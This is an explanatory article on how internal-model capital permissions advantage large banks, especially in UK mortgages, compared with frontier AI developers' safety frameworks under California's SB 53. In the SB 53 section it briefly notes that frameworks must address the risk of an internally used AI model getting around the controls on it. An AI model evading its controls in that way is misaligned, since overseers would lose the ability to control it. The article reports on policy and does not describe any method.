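# Self-assessment permissions as a competitive advantage for large banks and frontier AI developers

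## What are internal-model permissions and AI safety frameworks?

An internal-model permission is a supervisor's approval for a bank to use its own risk estimates in calculating its capital requirement, the minimum funding that must come from shareholders and other sources able to absorb losses. A safety framework is an AI developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Large banks have had internal-model permissions for their lending since about 2008. In 2025, California passed a law requiring safety frameworks from only the largest AI developers. Both kinds of rule rely partly on companies' own risk assessments, and critics have accused both of protecting large companies from smaller ones.

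### Why banks need capital

A bank takes deposits, borrows from investors and lends the money out. When borrowers fail to repay, the bank still owes its depositors the full amount, so its shareholders bear the loss first. Their money, together with the profits the bank has kept, is its capital. A bank with £100 of loans, £95 of deposits and £5 of capital can lose £4 and still repay everyone, but if it loses £6, it is insolvent.

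Capital is a source of funding that a bank lends out like any other but never has to repay. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, calls the common picture of capital as a pot of money in reserve misleading. The Bank's page for the general public, *What is capital?*, uses that picture too, describing banks as setting capital aside. Shareholders carry more risk than lenders and generally expect a higher return, which is why banks care so much about how much capital each loan needs.

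A bank's capital is meant to absorb unexpected losses, while the interest it charges on loans covers the losses it expects. Farag and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default. The bank can break even by charging everyone slightly more than 5% interest, but it needs capital for years when far more than five people default.

Without regulation, banks would probably fund their lending with too little capital. Governments insure deposits and rescue failing banks, as the British government did with several in 2008, so depositors and investors have less reason to watch what a bank does with their money. Taxpayers then bear part of the risk while shareholders keep the profit. Regulators set a minimum level of capital to shift that risk back to shareholders.

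### The arithmetic

The minimum depends on what the bank has lent and to whom. Each loan gets a risk weight, the percentage of it that counts in the calculation, and two multiplications do the rest:

- loan × risk weight = risk-weighted assets
- risk-weighted assets × required ratio = capital requirement

A £200,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 50% has a risk-weighted amount of £100,000. If the required capital ratio is 8%, the bank must hold £8,000 of capital against the loan. With a risk weight of 25%, the requirement falls to £4,000, although the borrower and house are the same.

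The ratio has gone up since regulators first agreed on 8%. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) puts the right level for the British banking system at around 13% of risk-weighted assets, counting only better-quality capital. At that ratio, the mortgage with the 50% weight needs £13,000 of capital. Individual banks face different ratios, but the argument about internal models is mostly about the risk weight and who gets to calculate it.

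### From fixed weights to a choice of methods

The Basel Committee is a forum of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. It writes international standards that its members agree to put into national rules. Its first capital accord, Basel I, dates from 1988. Fairness between banks was already a concern, but the worry then was that banks in lenient countries had an edge over banks in strict ones.

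The Basel Committee, which sits at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), made Basel I deliberately crude. The accord had only five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Loans to the governments of rich countries got zero or close to it, short-term loans to other banks got 20%, home mortgages got 50% and ordinary commercial lending got 100%. The drafters admitted that they had made "broad-brush judgements". A mortgage for a third of a house's value carried the same weight as one for nearly all of it, and that weight was the same at a country's biggest bank as at its smallest building society.

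That changed with Basel II, which the Committee published in 2004 after almost six years of preparation. Banks had already been able to use their own models since the late 1990s for market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets such as shares and currencies. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004) extended the idea to ordinary lending and set out two main methods for it.

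Under the standardised approach, regulators still set the risk weight for each class of loan, but with finer classes than before. Benetton, Eckley and colleagues (2017) report in *Specialisation in mortgage risk under Basel II* that the British weight for mortgages is 35% on the part of the loan up to 80% of the property's value and 75% on the rest. So a £180,000 mortgage on a £200,000 house has £160,000 weighted at 35% and £20,000 at 75%, for a total of £71,000 of risk-weighted assets, compared with £90,000 under Basel I. Basel II therefore also eased capital requirements somewhat for small lenders that used the regulators' figures.

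The other method is the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which a bank's own estimates of credit risk go into a formula that sets its capital requirement. Banks with permission to use it are called IRB banks, and those that use regulators' weights are called standardised banks.

### What an IRB bank estimates, and what its supervisor approves

The overview chapter of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* lists the quantities a bank may estimate for itself. The main ones are the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year; the loss given default, the share of the debt the bank would not recover; and the exposure at default, the amount the borrower would owe when they defaulted. For some loans the remaining term matters too.

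A lot of information can go into these estimates. APRA's *Demystifying credit risk capital requirements for housing loans* (2024), a paper from Australia's bank supervisor, mentions the borrower's occupation, debts and past arrears, whether they have paid ahead of schedule, and whether the property is a house or a flat. The standardised approach ignores most of this.

It is tempting to say that IRB banks set their own capital requirements, but that goes too far. The bank supplies the inputs and the regulator supplies the formula. For mortgages the formula works roughly like this. It takes the bank's PD and raises it to the level one would expect in an economic slump so bad that only one year in a thousand should be worse. It then subtracts the ordinary PD, because capital is meant for unexpected losses, and multiplies the difference by the loss given default:

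- capital per £1 of loan = loss given default × (slump PD − ordinary PD)

If a bank estimates a PD of 1% and expects to lose 20% of the debt when a borrower defaults, the basic Basel formula gives a slump PD of about 11%. The capital requirement is 20% of the 10-point difference between the two PDs, or 2% of the loan. With a required ratio of 8%, that is equivalent to a risk weight of 25%. If the bank's model instead estimates a PD of 0.5%, the slump PD drops to about 6.7% and the risk weight to about 16%. On a £200,000 mortgage, this reduces the requirement from roughly £4,000 to £2,500. Some national regulators add multipliers (APRA's are large), but a lower estimate still reduces the requirement, which gives every IRB bank a financial reason to prefer low estimates.

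Supervisors therefore have to approve the bank's rating system, meaning the data, models, staff and controls that produce the estimates, rather than check each loan. The minimum requirements chapter of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* requires a bank to show that it has used a broadly suitable system for at least three years before it qualifies. The ratings must play an essential part in how the bank actually approves loans and manages risk, so it cannot use a separate, more favorable model for the regulator. The unit that runs the models must be independent of the people who make the loans, internal auditors must review the system every year, and the bank must add a safety margin to its estimates that grows with the likely error. These requirements continue after approval, and if a bank falls short and does not fix the problem, its supervisor can reconsider the permission.

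Mostly large banks applied. Benetton and colleagues describe the permissions as costly to get and keep, and report that size, rather than the riskiness of a lender's loans, mainly determined which British lenders adopted the IRB approach. In Australia, only six of the largest banks had approval in 2024. APRA says any bank that can model its risks well enough may apply, but concedes that this may not be cost-effective for some smaller banks, which lack the necessary scale and spread of loans.

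APRA also says openly that the IRB approach should usually produce a lower capital requirement than the standardised approach. It calibrated the rules that way partly to match capital more closely to risk and partly to encourage banks to invest in better risk modelling. Australian banks reported an average risk weight for housing loans of 22% under the IRB approach and 36% under the standardised approach. Other charges on IRB banks narrow that gap considerably.

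### Safety frameworks and the laws that require them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several wrote safety frameworks before any American law required them to. When Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, endorsed the California bill, it cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy and similar documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

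California's legislators first passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have created new liability for harms from AI, required developers to build in a way to shut their models down, and required cloud computing firms to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They favoured a "trust but verify" approach, and a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law built around disclosure. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains how the law works, though Singer is not an independent observer because he was a lead writer of the experts' report.

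SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company tests its models for the risk of catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths from an AI-assisted biological weapon. The framework must also explain what protections the company puts in place, how it responds to dangerous incidents, and how it keeps outsiders out of its systems. These requirements extend to models that only the company's staff use, and the framework must address the risk that such a model gets around the controls on it.

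The legislators did not prescribe a standard or method for doing this. Each developer writes its own framework, publishes it, and must then follow it. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The full set of duties applies only to companies above a revenue threshold, and only for their models above a computing-power threshold. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 Mondaq article.

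AI safety frameworks loosely resemble internal-model permissions in banking. An IRB bank needs its supervisor's approval before it can use its models, and a common formula converts its estimates into the capital it must hold. California has no equivalent of either step for AI developers. In its framework, a developer both describes its risks and chooses how to respond to them.

The argument also involves companies that publish open-weight models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download, run and modify these models' trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Developers of closed models keep the parameters on computers they control and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies. Open-weight publishers are not all small, and one can also be a frontier developer.

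### Effect, motive and merit

In disputes over such rules, people often use "entrenchment" and "regulatory capture" almost interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. Entrenchment happens when a rule protects established firms from rivals, whether or not anyone intended it. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry. Either can occur without the other. A well-meant rule can entrench the largest firms by accident, and an industry can capture its regulator in a way that benefits every firm in it, including small ones.

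Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one: that a rule favours large firms, that large firms sought it for that reason, and that the rule is bad overall. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

The effect of a rule shows up in costs, prices and market shares. Basel II is unusually good for studying this because every British mortgage lender had the same 50% risk weight until the switch, when the weights diverged between two groups of lenders. Researchers can compare the two groups before and after the change, which shows the rule's effect in a way that banks' statements about it cannot.

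Motive is harder to establish. The Basel Committee consulted extensively with the banking industry while drafting Basel II, so banks had access, but that doesn't prove large banks used it to gain an advantage over small ones. The Committee said it aimed to reward better risk measurement, but that isn't decisive either, since regulators can be expected to give respectable reasons for what they do. A convincing case for regulatory capture would need more specific evidence, such as a proposal that large banks pressed on reluctant supervisors and that then appeared in the final text.

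Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 can be read in two opposite ways. The company said that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, and that without it developers might face growing pressure to cut back on safety in order to compete. On a suspicious reading, Anthropic wants the state to impose on its competitors costs it has already paid. On a more charitable one, it wants to keep up expensive precautions without losing business to rivals that drop them. Both readings fit the text, and Anthropic could have both motives. We can't infer much about small developers from either, since Anthropic also praised the bill for exempting startups. Whether that exemption works has to be judged by the bill's effects.

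Whether a rule is good depends on all its effects, including the harm it prevents and the competition it reduces, and not only on whether it treats firms equally. APRA accepts that the IRB approach gives large banks a lower capital requirement, but argues that it is still worthwhile because it encourages better risk management and other rules limit the benefit. APRA is defending its own work, but a rule can favour large firms and still be worth having. Proof that permissions made lending cheaper for large banks would establish that they had an advantage. Judging whether the public lost by it would also require data on defaults and losses, to check whether the loans were as safe as the models estimated.

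## How can a permission become a competitive advantage?

An internal-model permission lowers the cost of funding every loan it covers. The cost of building and running the models depends much less on how many loans a bank makes, so a large bank can spread it over far more lending than a small one. Before Basel II took effect, economists built several theories on this difference, but they disagree about how it affects risk. In one model, banks with permissions can end up smaller than their rivals.

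### A worked example

Suppose a standardised bank and an IRB bank each lend £100,000 on a mortgage and must meet a capital ratio of 12%. If the standardised risk weight is 35%, the first bank has £35,000 of risk-weighted assets and needs £4,200 of capital. If the IRB bank's models produce a weight of 5%, it has £5,000 of risk-weighted assets and needs £600.

The IRB bank can borrow the other £3,600 instead of getting it from shareholders. If capital costs 8 percentage points a year more than debt, this saves the bank £288 a year, or about 29 basis points (0.29%) of the loan. On these assumptions, each 10-percentage-point reduction in risk weight saves roughly 10 basis points a year.

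Even small differences in price can matter because mortgages are easy to compare. In *Leverage Regulation and Market Structure*, a set of lecture slides on British mortgages, Benetton (2020) notes that a 30-basis-point difference can move a loan from first place to below tenth in the "best buy" tables. He also quotes the economists Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, who argue that a bank could lose most of its business if its funding cost rose by 20 basis points relative to its competitors.

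The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though. Benetton's example uses weights of 35% and 13%, which would reduce the saving here to 21 basis points. The 8-point premium is even more doubtful. A bank with more capital is safer, so its shareholders should accept a lower return, but economists dispute how much of the extra cost this offsets. With a 4-point premium, the £288 becomes £144. The saving also shrinks if the bank keeps more capital than the rules require and doesn't reduce it after getting permission.

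The bank can use the money to charge borrowers less, pay depositors more or increase its profits. According to *Internally-Assessed Bank Capital Requirements and Loan Portfolio Spreads* (2023), earlier theoretical work suggests that banks adopting the IRB approach should charge lower margins on their loans. A bank with few competitors has less reason to do so. Even if the bank doesn't charge borrowers less, it still has an advantage because it can retain the extra profit as capital and lend more.

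### How size decides who applies

Suppose, again for illustration, running the models costs £5 million a year. At £288 per mortgage, the bank needs about 17,400 mortgages of £100,000, a book of about £1.7 billion, to cover the cost.

| Mortgage book | Yearly saving on capital | Cost of models, in basis points of the book | Yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 million | £1.4 million | 100 | −£3.6 million |
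| £1.7 billion | £5 million | 29 | about zero |
| £10 billion | £28.8 million | 5 | +£23.8 million |
| £100 billion | £288 million | 0.5 | +£283 million |

A £100 billion lender would in practice spend more on its models than a £2 billion lender, but this doesn't matter much as long as the cost grows more slowly than the lending. The break-even size is sensitive to the assumptions. It rises to £2.4 billion with Benetton's weights, and to about £3.5 billion if capital costs only 4 percentage points more than debt.

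Small banks also see too few defaults to estimate default rates reliably. If 0.5% of borrowers default each year, a lender with 5,000 mortgages sees about 25 defaults, and chance could easily make that 20 or 30. A lender with 500,000 mortgages sees about 2,500, and chance typically moves that total by only 2% or so. Since an IRB bank must add a safety margin that grows with the likely error in its estimates, a small bank would probably save less on each loan even if it got the models for free.

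Once a bank has paid for its models, their cost hardly affects the price of its next mortgage, but the capital saving lets it charge less. Large banks can therefore use most of the 29 basis points to undercut competitors. That would explain why Benetton and colleagues found that size mattered most to adoption in Britain.

### Why a choice of methods can hurt small banks

Hakenes and Schnabel (2006), in *Bank Size and Risk-Taking under Basel II*, modelled how this difference in costs would affect competition. Their model has one large bank and many small ones. Each small bank operates in its own local market, where its only competitor is a branch of the large bank. The banks compete for a fixed total of deposits, so one bank can gain deposits only if another loses them. They don't compete for borrowers, because Hakenes and Schnabel assume that large and small banks mostly serve different kinds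 of firm.

Each bank invests in one of two projects. The safe project has the higher average return, while the risky one succeeds less often but pays more when it does. In the paper's numerical example, £100 put into the safe project has a two-thirds chance of becoming £200, and £100 put into the risky one has a one-third chance of becoming £350. If the project fails, the whole £100 is lost. These returns are unrealistic for a bank, but they make the logic easy to follow.

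A bank might still choose the risky project, because limited liability means its owners don't have to repay depositors out of their own pockets if it fails. Suppose the bank owes depositors £40 for every £100 it invests. The safe project has a two-thirds chance of leaving the owners £160 after depositors are repaid, for an expected profit of £107. The risky one has a one-third chance of leaving them £310, for an expected profit of £103, so they choose the safe project. If competition forces the bank to promise depositors £60 instead, the expected profits fall to £93 for the safe project and £97 for the risky one, and the owners choose the risky one. The bank repays depositors only when its project succeeds, so the larger debt reduces the expected profit less for the project that succeeds less often.

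Fiercer competition for deposits therefore leads banks to take more risk. Capital requirements counter this, because a bank with more money from shareholders owes less to depositors. But in the model, capital costs more than even the safe project earns on average, so a flat requirement reduces risk at a high cost.

Internal ratings improve on a flat capital requirement if every bank uses them. Suppose the flat requirement is 10% of everything a bank invests, and the regulator replaces it with 5% for the safe project and 15% for the risky one. Banks that choose the safe project now need less capital, and the risky project is less profitable, so competition must be fiercer than before to make a bank choose the risky one. Small banks can even win deposits from the large bank in some conditions. The reform is worthwhile as long as the fixed cost of the rating systems is not too high.

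This depends on banks reporting their risks truthfully and on regulators setting the right requirements, and Hakenes and Schnabel assume both. Truthful reporting matters because the best requirements in their model would be 0% for the safe project and 100% for the risky one, which would be reckless if a bank could pass off the risky project as the safe one.

Suppose banks can now choose their method, but the fixed cost of internal ratings is high enough that only the large bank adopts them. Its capital requirement drops to 5%, while the small banks stay at 10%. Each pound of deposits is now more valuable to the large bank, so it offers depositors a higher rate. If competition was already mild, the small banks raise their rates by half as much and lose some of their deposits. If competition was stronger, they may do better to raise their rates sharply to win customers back, and at those rates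 they prefer the risky project.

So the small banks choose risky projects at a level of competition where they would previously have chosen safe ones. The large bank was already choosing the safe project, so it can't offset this by becoming safer, and total risk goes up. Small banks lose profits whether or not they switch to risky projects. Even the large bank can lose profits if the small banks' higher rates draw away enough of its deposits.

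I find the claim about small banks' profits more convincing than the claim about total risk.

Hakenes and Schnabel concede that if banks could choose from a range of risks, the large bank might become safer while the small ones became riskier, and total risk could rise or fall. The harm to small banks requires only a fixed cost that keeps them from getting the permission and a lower cost per loan for the competitor that gets it. Hakenes and Schnabel kept their conclusions about small banks and total risk in the 2011 journal version, though they wrote only that total risk "may" rise.

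In the model, large banks also have a reason to lobby for complicated rules, because a more sophisticated approach has a higher fixed cost and fewer small banks adopt it. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest that Basel II might be a product of regulatory capture, but their only evidence is that large banks appear to benefit.

They propose three remedies: make the IRB approach cheaper to adopt, subsidise small banks that adopt it, or let small banks pool their data and share rating systems. They favour pooling, because a cheaper approach might be less reliable and public subsidies were unlikely. Pooling would help with both the fixed cost and the shortage of default data, although bank secrecy laws could hinder it.

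### Why lenders might specialise

Hakenes and Schnabel left out competition for borrowers. *Loan Pricing Under Basel Capital Requirements* (Repullo and Suarez, working paper 2003, journal article 2004) studies it in a perfectly competitive market for business loans.

Under the standardised approach, most businesses without an external credit rating get a weight of 100%, however safe they are. Under the IRB approach, the weight rises with the borrower's PD. Suppose it is 50% for a safe firm and 150% for a risky one. At the cost of capital used in the mortgage example, an IRB bank can charge the safe firm 48 basis points less than a standardised bank can, while the standardised bank has the same advantage with the risky firm. Safe firms therefore borrow from IRB banks and pay less than before, and risky firms avoid paying more by borrowing from standardised banks.

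In this account, the sorting comes entirely from differences in capital costs, not from banks gambling with depositors' money, but it can still leave some banks with too little capital. *Will Basel II Lead to a Specialization of Unsophisticated Banks on High-Risk Borrowers?* (Rime, 2005) also predicts that large, sophisticated banks will attract the safer borrowers. Rime points out that a standardised bank's capital requirement doesn't properly reflect the extra risk it takes on. IRB banks end up with more adequate capital and standardised banks with less adequate capital, and the net effect on financial stability is ambiguous.

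The argument is slightly different for British mortgages, because standardised banks were not cheaper on any type of loan. Benetton's slides show that large lenders had an advantage at every loan-to-value ratio (LTV), the mortgage as a percentage of the property's value. The advantage was relatively greater at low LTVs, which is enough for lenders to specialise.

To see why, suppose each bank has £1 million of capital to spare and must choose between mortgages with low and high LTVs. The standardised weights are 35% for the low-LTV loans and 39% for loans of 90% of the property's value, and the IRB weights are, for illustration, 5% and 30%. At a capital ratio of 12%, the £1 million supports:

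| | Low-LTV mortgages | High-LTV mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| IRB bank | £167 million | £28 million |
| Standardised bank | £24 million | £21 million |

The IRB bank gives up £6 of low-LTV lending for every £1 of high-LTV lending it makes, whereas the standardised bank gives up little more than £1. High-LTV mortgages are therefore a natural niche for the small bank, even though each pound of its capital still supports less of that lending than a pound of the IRB bank's. A gap of 9 basis points is also easier to make up through better service or local knowledge than a gap of 29.

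### How IRB banks could lose market share

All of these theories take the capital rules as given. In *The Basel II Accord*, a paper from the Center for Financial Studies in Frankfurt, Feess and Hege (2004) instead asked how a regulator should set those rules if IRB banks can lie about their risks. They assumed, as an extreme case, that the regulator can neither detect nor punish a false report.

The model has two banks with equal capital. Half the available loans are safe, and half are risky and tend to go bad together. One bank can invest in a rating system that tells the two kinds apart perfectly, and it then picks its loans first. The other bank can't tell them apart and takes what is left. The regulator sets each bank's capital requirement, which determines how much it can lend, and tries to limit the expected damage from bank failures.

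If the IRB bank prefers safe loans, the regulator should give it a low capital requirement so that it does more of the lending. The other bank shrinks and is left with worse borrowers. Interest rates rise because any new competitor would find only risky loans available. The IRB bank's profits make it even safer. Feess and Hege regard this as an improvement overall, despite the harm to the smaller bank.

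But the IRB bank could also use its ratings to find risky loans and report them as safe. If the loans do well, its shareholders keep the profit, and if they do badly, depositors or their insurer bear part of the loss. This is more tempting when the bank has little capital, or when safe loans earn only slightly more on average than risky ones. It also becomes more tempting as the bank grows relative to its capital, so the regulator may have to raise the IRB bank's capital requirement to keep the bank small.

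In Feess and Hege's formulas, a small change in how often safe loans succeed can change how much of the market the IRB bank should have. Suppose each bank's capital equals 5% of all lending in the economy, and risky loans succeed half the time on average. If safe loans succeed at least 63% of the time, the IRB bank can safely have about two thirds of the market or more. Between 60% and 63%, it should still be the larger bank, but the regulator has to limit its share. Below 60%, it should have less than half the market and a higher capital requirement than its competitor.

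A bank in that position would rather not apply for permission. It could buy the rating system, keep it secret and use it to pick risky loans while staying on the standardised approach. Feess and Hege conclude that the regulator might have to pay the bank to register. They also warn that rapid adoption of the IRB approach would not prove that the arrangement was efficient, since banks might be investing in ratings to take more risk.

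IRB banks shrink only if a regulator recognises the temptation to misreport and raises their requirements. The Basel Committee was offering lower requirements to encourage adoption, so this is not a forecast that IRB banks would shrink under Basel II. The journal version, *The Basel Accord and The Value of Bank Differentiation* (2012), puts more weight on the case for keeping sophisticated banks safe and leaving loans that tend to fail together to smaller banks, but it still finds that misreporting calls for stricter capital requirements.

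### Which predictions data can test

Prices are the clearest test of whether permissions give lenders an advantage. If they do, IRB lenders' mortgages should have become cheaper relative to standardised lenders' after Basel II, most of all at low LTVs, where the difference in risk weights is greatest. Large banks might have lower costs for other reasons, such as cheaper borrowing, but there is no obvious reason for those advantages to have grown mainly at low LTVs.

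Data on who lends to whom can test whether small lenders moved towards high-LTV mortgages. But such a shift wouldn't settle which theory is right, because both specialisation and the competition for deposits in Hakenes and Schnabel's model lead small banks to take more risk. Deposit data would help to distinguish the two, because in their model large banks should raise deposit rates after getting permission and small banks should lose deposits, whereas specialisation can happen without either.

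Banks have never all used internal ratings, so researchers can only simulate that case, as Benetton has done for British mortgages. Total risk is also hard to measure, because banking crises are rare and have many causes.

Market shares are easy to measure, but growth in the share of IRB banks could be interpreted in two ways. Hakenes and Schnabel would see a distortion of competition, while Feess and Hege might see safer banks taking over more of the lending. We can only distinguish between these explanations with records of defaults.

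## How much did internal models help large lenders in the British mortgage market?

After Basel II, British lenders with internal-model permissions cut their rates on low-LTV mortgages, relative to their rates on high-LTV mortgages, by about 0.3 percentage points more than other lenders did. In a later simulation, their lower capital requirements account for about a fifth of market concentration. The price evidence is stronger because it comes from rates that lenders actually charged before and after Basel II.

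### Prices before and after Basel II

When the uniform 50% risk weight ended in January 2008, weights fell for all lenders, but much further for IRB banks. By 2015, the average IRB weight on mortgages below 50% LTV was about 30 percentage points lower than the standardised weight of 35%. Above 80% LTV, the gap was less than 15 points. The average weight on HSBC's modelled British mortgages was 5%, according to *BoE floor could double capital charges on HSBC’s UK home loans*, an article on the trade site Risk.net.

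Benetton and colleagues matched records of about 7 million mortgages, made between April 2005 and December 2015, to their lenders' risk weights and capital requirements. Lenders that used internal models kept their risk weights at each loan-to-value ratio confidential, but had given them to their supervisor and to the Competition and Markets Authority, which was investigating retail banking. The main price comparison covers 85 banks and building societies. The 17 that used internal models made 87% of the loans.

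Comparing large and small lenders' prices would not isolate the effect of risk weights, and neither would comparing prices before and after 2008, since the Bank of England cut its policy rate sharply that year and all mortgage rates fell. Benetton and colleagues therefore combined three comparisons: before and after Basel II, IRB and standardised lenders, and mortgages up to and above 75% LTV. Economists call this a triple difference. The average rates show how it works:

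| | Before Basel II | After Basel II | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low LTV, IRB lenders | 5.21% | 3.42% | −1.79 |
| Low LTV, standardised lenders | 5.20% | 3.94% | −1.26 |
| High LTV, IRB lenders | 5.24% | 4.21% | −1.02 |
| High LTV, standardised lenders | 5.29% | 4.40% | −0.89 |

Before the switch, IRB and standardised lenders charged almost the same for low-LTV mortgages. Afterwards, IRB lenders' rates on these loans fell by 53 basis points more than standardised lenders' rates. On high-LTV loans, they fell by only 13 basis points more, which could easily be chance. Subtracting 13 from 53 leaves 40 basis points and removes the effect of anything that affected IRB lenders equally at all LTVs, such as a rise in their general borrowing costs.

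Some of the 40 basis points could still reflect changes in who was borrowing. Benetton and colleagues adjusted for the size of the loan relative to income, whether the borrower was a first-time buyer, whether the rate was fixed, and several other characteristics. That reduced the estimate to 31 basis points according to the text of their 2017 version, or 32 according to its results table. They used 32 when they published the study in 2021 as *Capital requirements and mortgage pricing*.

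This is only part of the price advantage. IRB lenders also had somewhat lower risk weights on high-LTV loans, and the method subtracts whatever they gained there. It measures the extra price cut on low-LTV loans, where the theory of specialisation predicted that permissions would matter most.

Lenders' portfolios also shifted as predicted. Benetton and colleagues divided mortgages into narrow LTV bands and calculated the share of each lender's new lending in each band. Compared with standardised lenders, IRB lenders raised the share of an average low-LTV band by about 5 percentage points and reduced the share of an average high-LTV band by about 7. The study's headline figure of 11 or 12 points combines these two changes.

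Most of the change behind that figure came from small lenders, whose average high-LTV band grew from 9% to 14% of their lending. The average IRB lender hardly changed its mix, with each kind of band moving by about one percentage point, so the figure does not reflect a surge of low-LTV lending by large banks.

### Could the financial crisis explain the price gap?

Basel II took effect in Britain during the financial crisis. Large banks had more exposure to American subprime mortgages than small lenders did, and relied more on selling their loans to investors. If they reacted by seeking safer borrowers, they would have cut rates on low-LTV loans even without any change in risk weights. The triple difference doesn't remove this effect, because it would differ between large lenders' low-LTV and high-LTV loans.

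Benetton and colleagues tested whether the financial crisis explained the price cuts. If it did, lenders that entered the crisis with little spare capital should have shown the same pattern of cuts, but they didn't. When the researchers accounted for both low spare capital and IRB status, the IRB effect rose to 45 basis points. They also checked whether IRB lenders whose borrowing costs had risen most made larger cuts at low LTVs, and found no measurable difference. This check is weaker because they had no data on borrowing costs for standardised lenders.

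The effect also seems to have lasted. The estimate is 70 basis points when 2005–06 is compared with 2009–10, and 37 when 2005–06 is compared with 2011–12. The crisis may therefore have widened the gap temporarily, but most of the original 32-basis-point estimate doesn't depend on the worst years. Across all the versions of the analysis that Benetton and colleagues tried, the estimate ranged from 26 to 70 basis points.

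Large lenders might instead have become better at picking reliable borrowers. The researchers tested this with repayment records for part of the sample. After Basel II, IRB lenders' low-LTV loans became relatively more likely to be in arrears by 2011, the opposite of what better selection would produce. This result held in seven of eight versions of the test but reversed in the eighth, which covered about 41,000 loans and included only lenders present throughout the period. The test makes better selection an unlikely explanation, but it is less reliable than the price results.

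The data also have gaps. For much of the period the researchers could see interest rates but not upfront fees, although the fees they could see didn't differ systematically between the two groups. They left out specialist lenders that were neither banks nor building societies. They also excluded Lloyds, one of Britain's largest mortgage lenders, from the early years because mergers had made its risk weights inconsistent.

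### What a lower risk weight was worth

The switch to Basel II was a single event, so Benetton and colleagues also studied differences in risk weights from 2009 to 2015. IRB lenders' models gave different weights to mortgages with the same LTV, and these weights changed over time. Suppose one bank's weight on 60% LTV mortgages falls by 10 points, while its other weights and its competitors' weights stay the same. If its interest rate on 60% LTV mortgages then falls relative to its other rates and its competitors' rates, the lower weight is a likely reason.

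On average, mortgage rates fell by one basis point for each percentage point cut from the risk weight. The 30-point gap below 50% LTV would therefore lower an IRB lender's rate by about 30 basis points. Benetton and colleagues estimate the difference at around £170 a year for someone borrowing half the value of a £200,000 home over 15 years.

These 30 basis points are close to the 32 from the triple difference partly by coincidence. The 30 basis points correspond to a 30-point gap in risk weights, or 1 basis point per point. The triple difference compares the gap at low LTVs with the gap at high LTVs. Those gaps differed by only about 12 points, so the triple difference implies nearly 3 basis points per point of risk weight.

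Benetton and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that lenders may pass on more of a cost change when it affects the whole market at once, as Basel II did. The second is that competition, regulation and interest rates changed after the crisis. Both are plausible, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The published version measures the effect against the capital requirement instead of the risk weight. *Capital requirements and mortgage pricing* reports that rates fell by 10 to 16 basis points for each one-point fall in the requirement, which is £1 less capital for every £100 lent. The 2017 version estimated 6 basis points, using data from the years after Basel II. At a required capital ratio of 12%, a 30-point gap in risk weights is a 3.6-point gap in capital requirements. That would imply a difference in mortgage rates of 36 to 58 basis points on the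 published estimate and about 22 on the earlier one.

The effect of risk weights on mortgage rates depended heavily on how much spare capital a lender had. For lenders with no more than 6 percentage points above their required ratio, rates moved by 1.7 basis points for each point of risk weight. For lenders with more, risk weights had no measurable effect. This makes sense, because a bank with plenty of capital gains little from needing less of it.

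These results may not carry over to other kinds of lending. British lenders advertise a mortgage rate and charge it to everyone they accept, while a business loan depends more on negotiation and on what the bank knows about the firm. Benetton and colleagues cite research on German business lending by Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel that also points to specialisation, but we can't infer the size of the effect there from the British estimates.

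### What permission did for one bank

CYBG, the owner of Clydesdale Bank and Yorkshire Bank, received permission in 2018 to use internal models for its mortgages and business loans. GlobalCapital's *CYBG's IRB boost shows how UK big banks benefit*, a commentary in the financial trade press, reports that this cut the bank's risk-weighted assets by about £4.5 billion for mortgages and by £800 million for business loans. Its ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets rose from about 11.4% to 15.3%.

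CYBG reduced its risk-weighted assets by £5.3 billion without raising any money or giving up any loans. At its old capital ratio of 11.4%, that reduction would free about £600 million of capital. The bank said it could now target parts of the market where it had previously been "difficult to compete effectively due to a disparity in capital requirements".

CYBG's borrowers were the same under both methods, so the reduction came entirely from the change of method. Comparisons between different banks are less clear because their borrowers may not be equally risky. GlobalCapital notes that either the standardised weights were too harsh or the internal models were too lenient, but CYBG's case doesn't show which.

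The case also shows that a medium-sized bank could get permission, though at considerable expense. GlobalCapital reports that Metro Bank had applied for permission for its mortgages and that two smaller lenders, OneSavings Bank and Charter Court, were preparing to apply. They evidently expected the benefit to exceed the cost. However, CYBG's statement is about its plans, and the capital figures alone don't show that it later cut its rates or won customers.

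### Estimating the effect on market shares

How much business large lenders owed to their permissions depends on what would have happened without those permissions. Lenders would have set different rates and responded to their competitors' changes, and some borrowers would have switched lenders or borrowed less. Benetton modelled these reactions in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Finance*.

His 2018 draft uses data on more than a million mortgages made in 2015 and 2016. He left out loans below 50% LTV, most of which went to homeowners who were refinancing. The gap in risk weights was largest on those loans, so the model excludes the part of the market where large lenders' advantage was greatest.

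In the model, a borrower chooses a lender, a type of interest rate and a maximum LTV, and then decides how much to borrow. The choice depends on the rate, the lender's brand and how many branches it has nearby. Borrowers don't always pick the cheapest offer. Benetton compares two lenders' mortgages with the same maximum LTV, the same type of rate and similar loan sizes, and finds that the more expensive one had the larger market share throughout the two years. A small lender therefore can't take all of a large lender's customers by charging slightly less.

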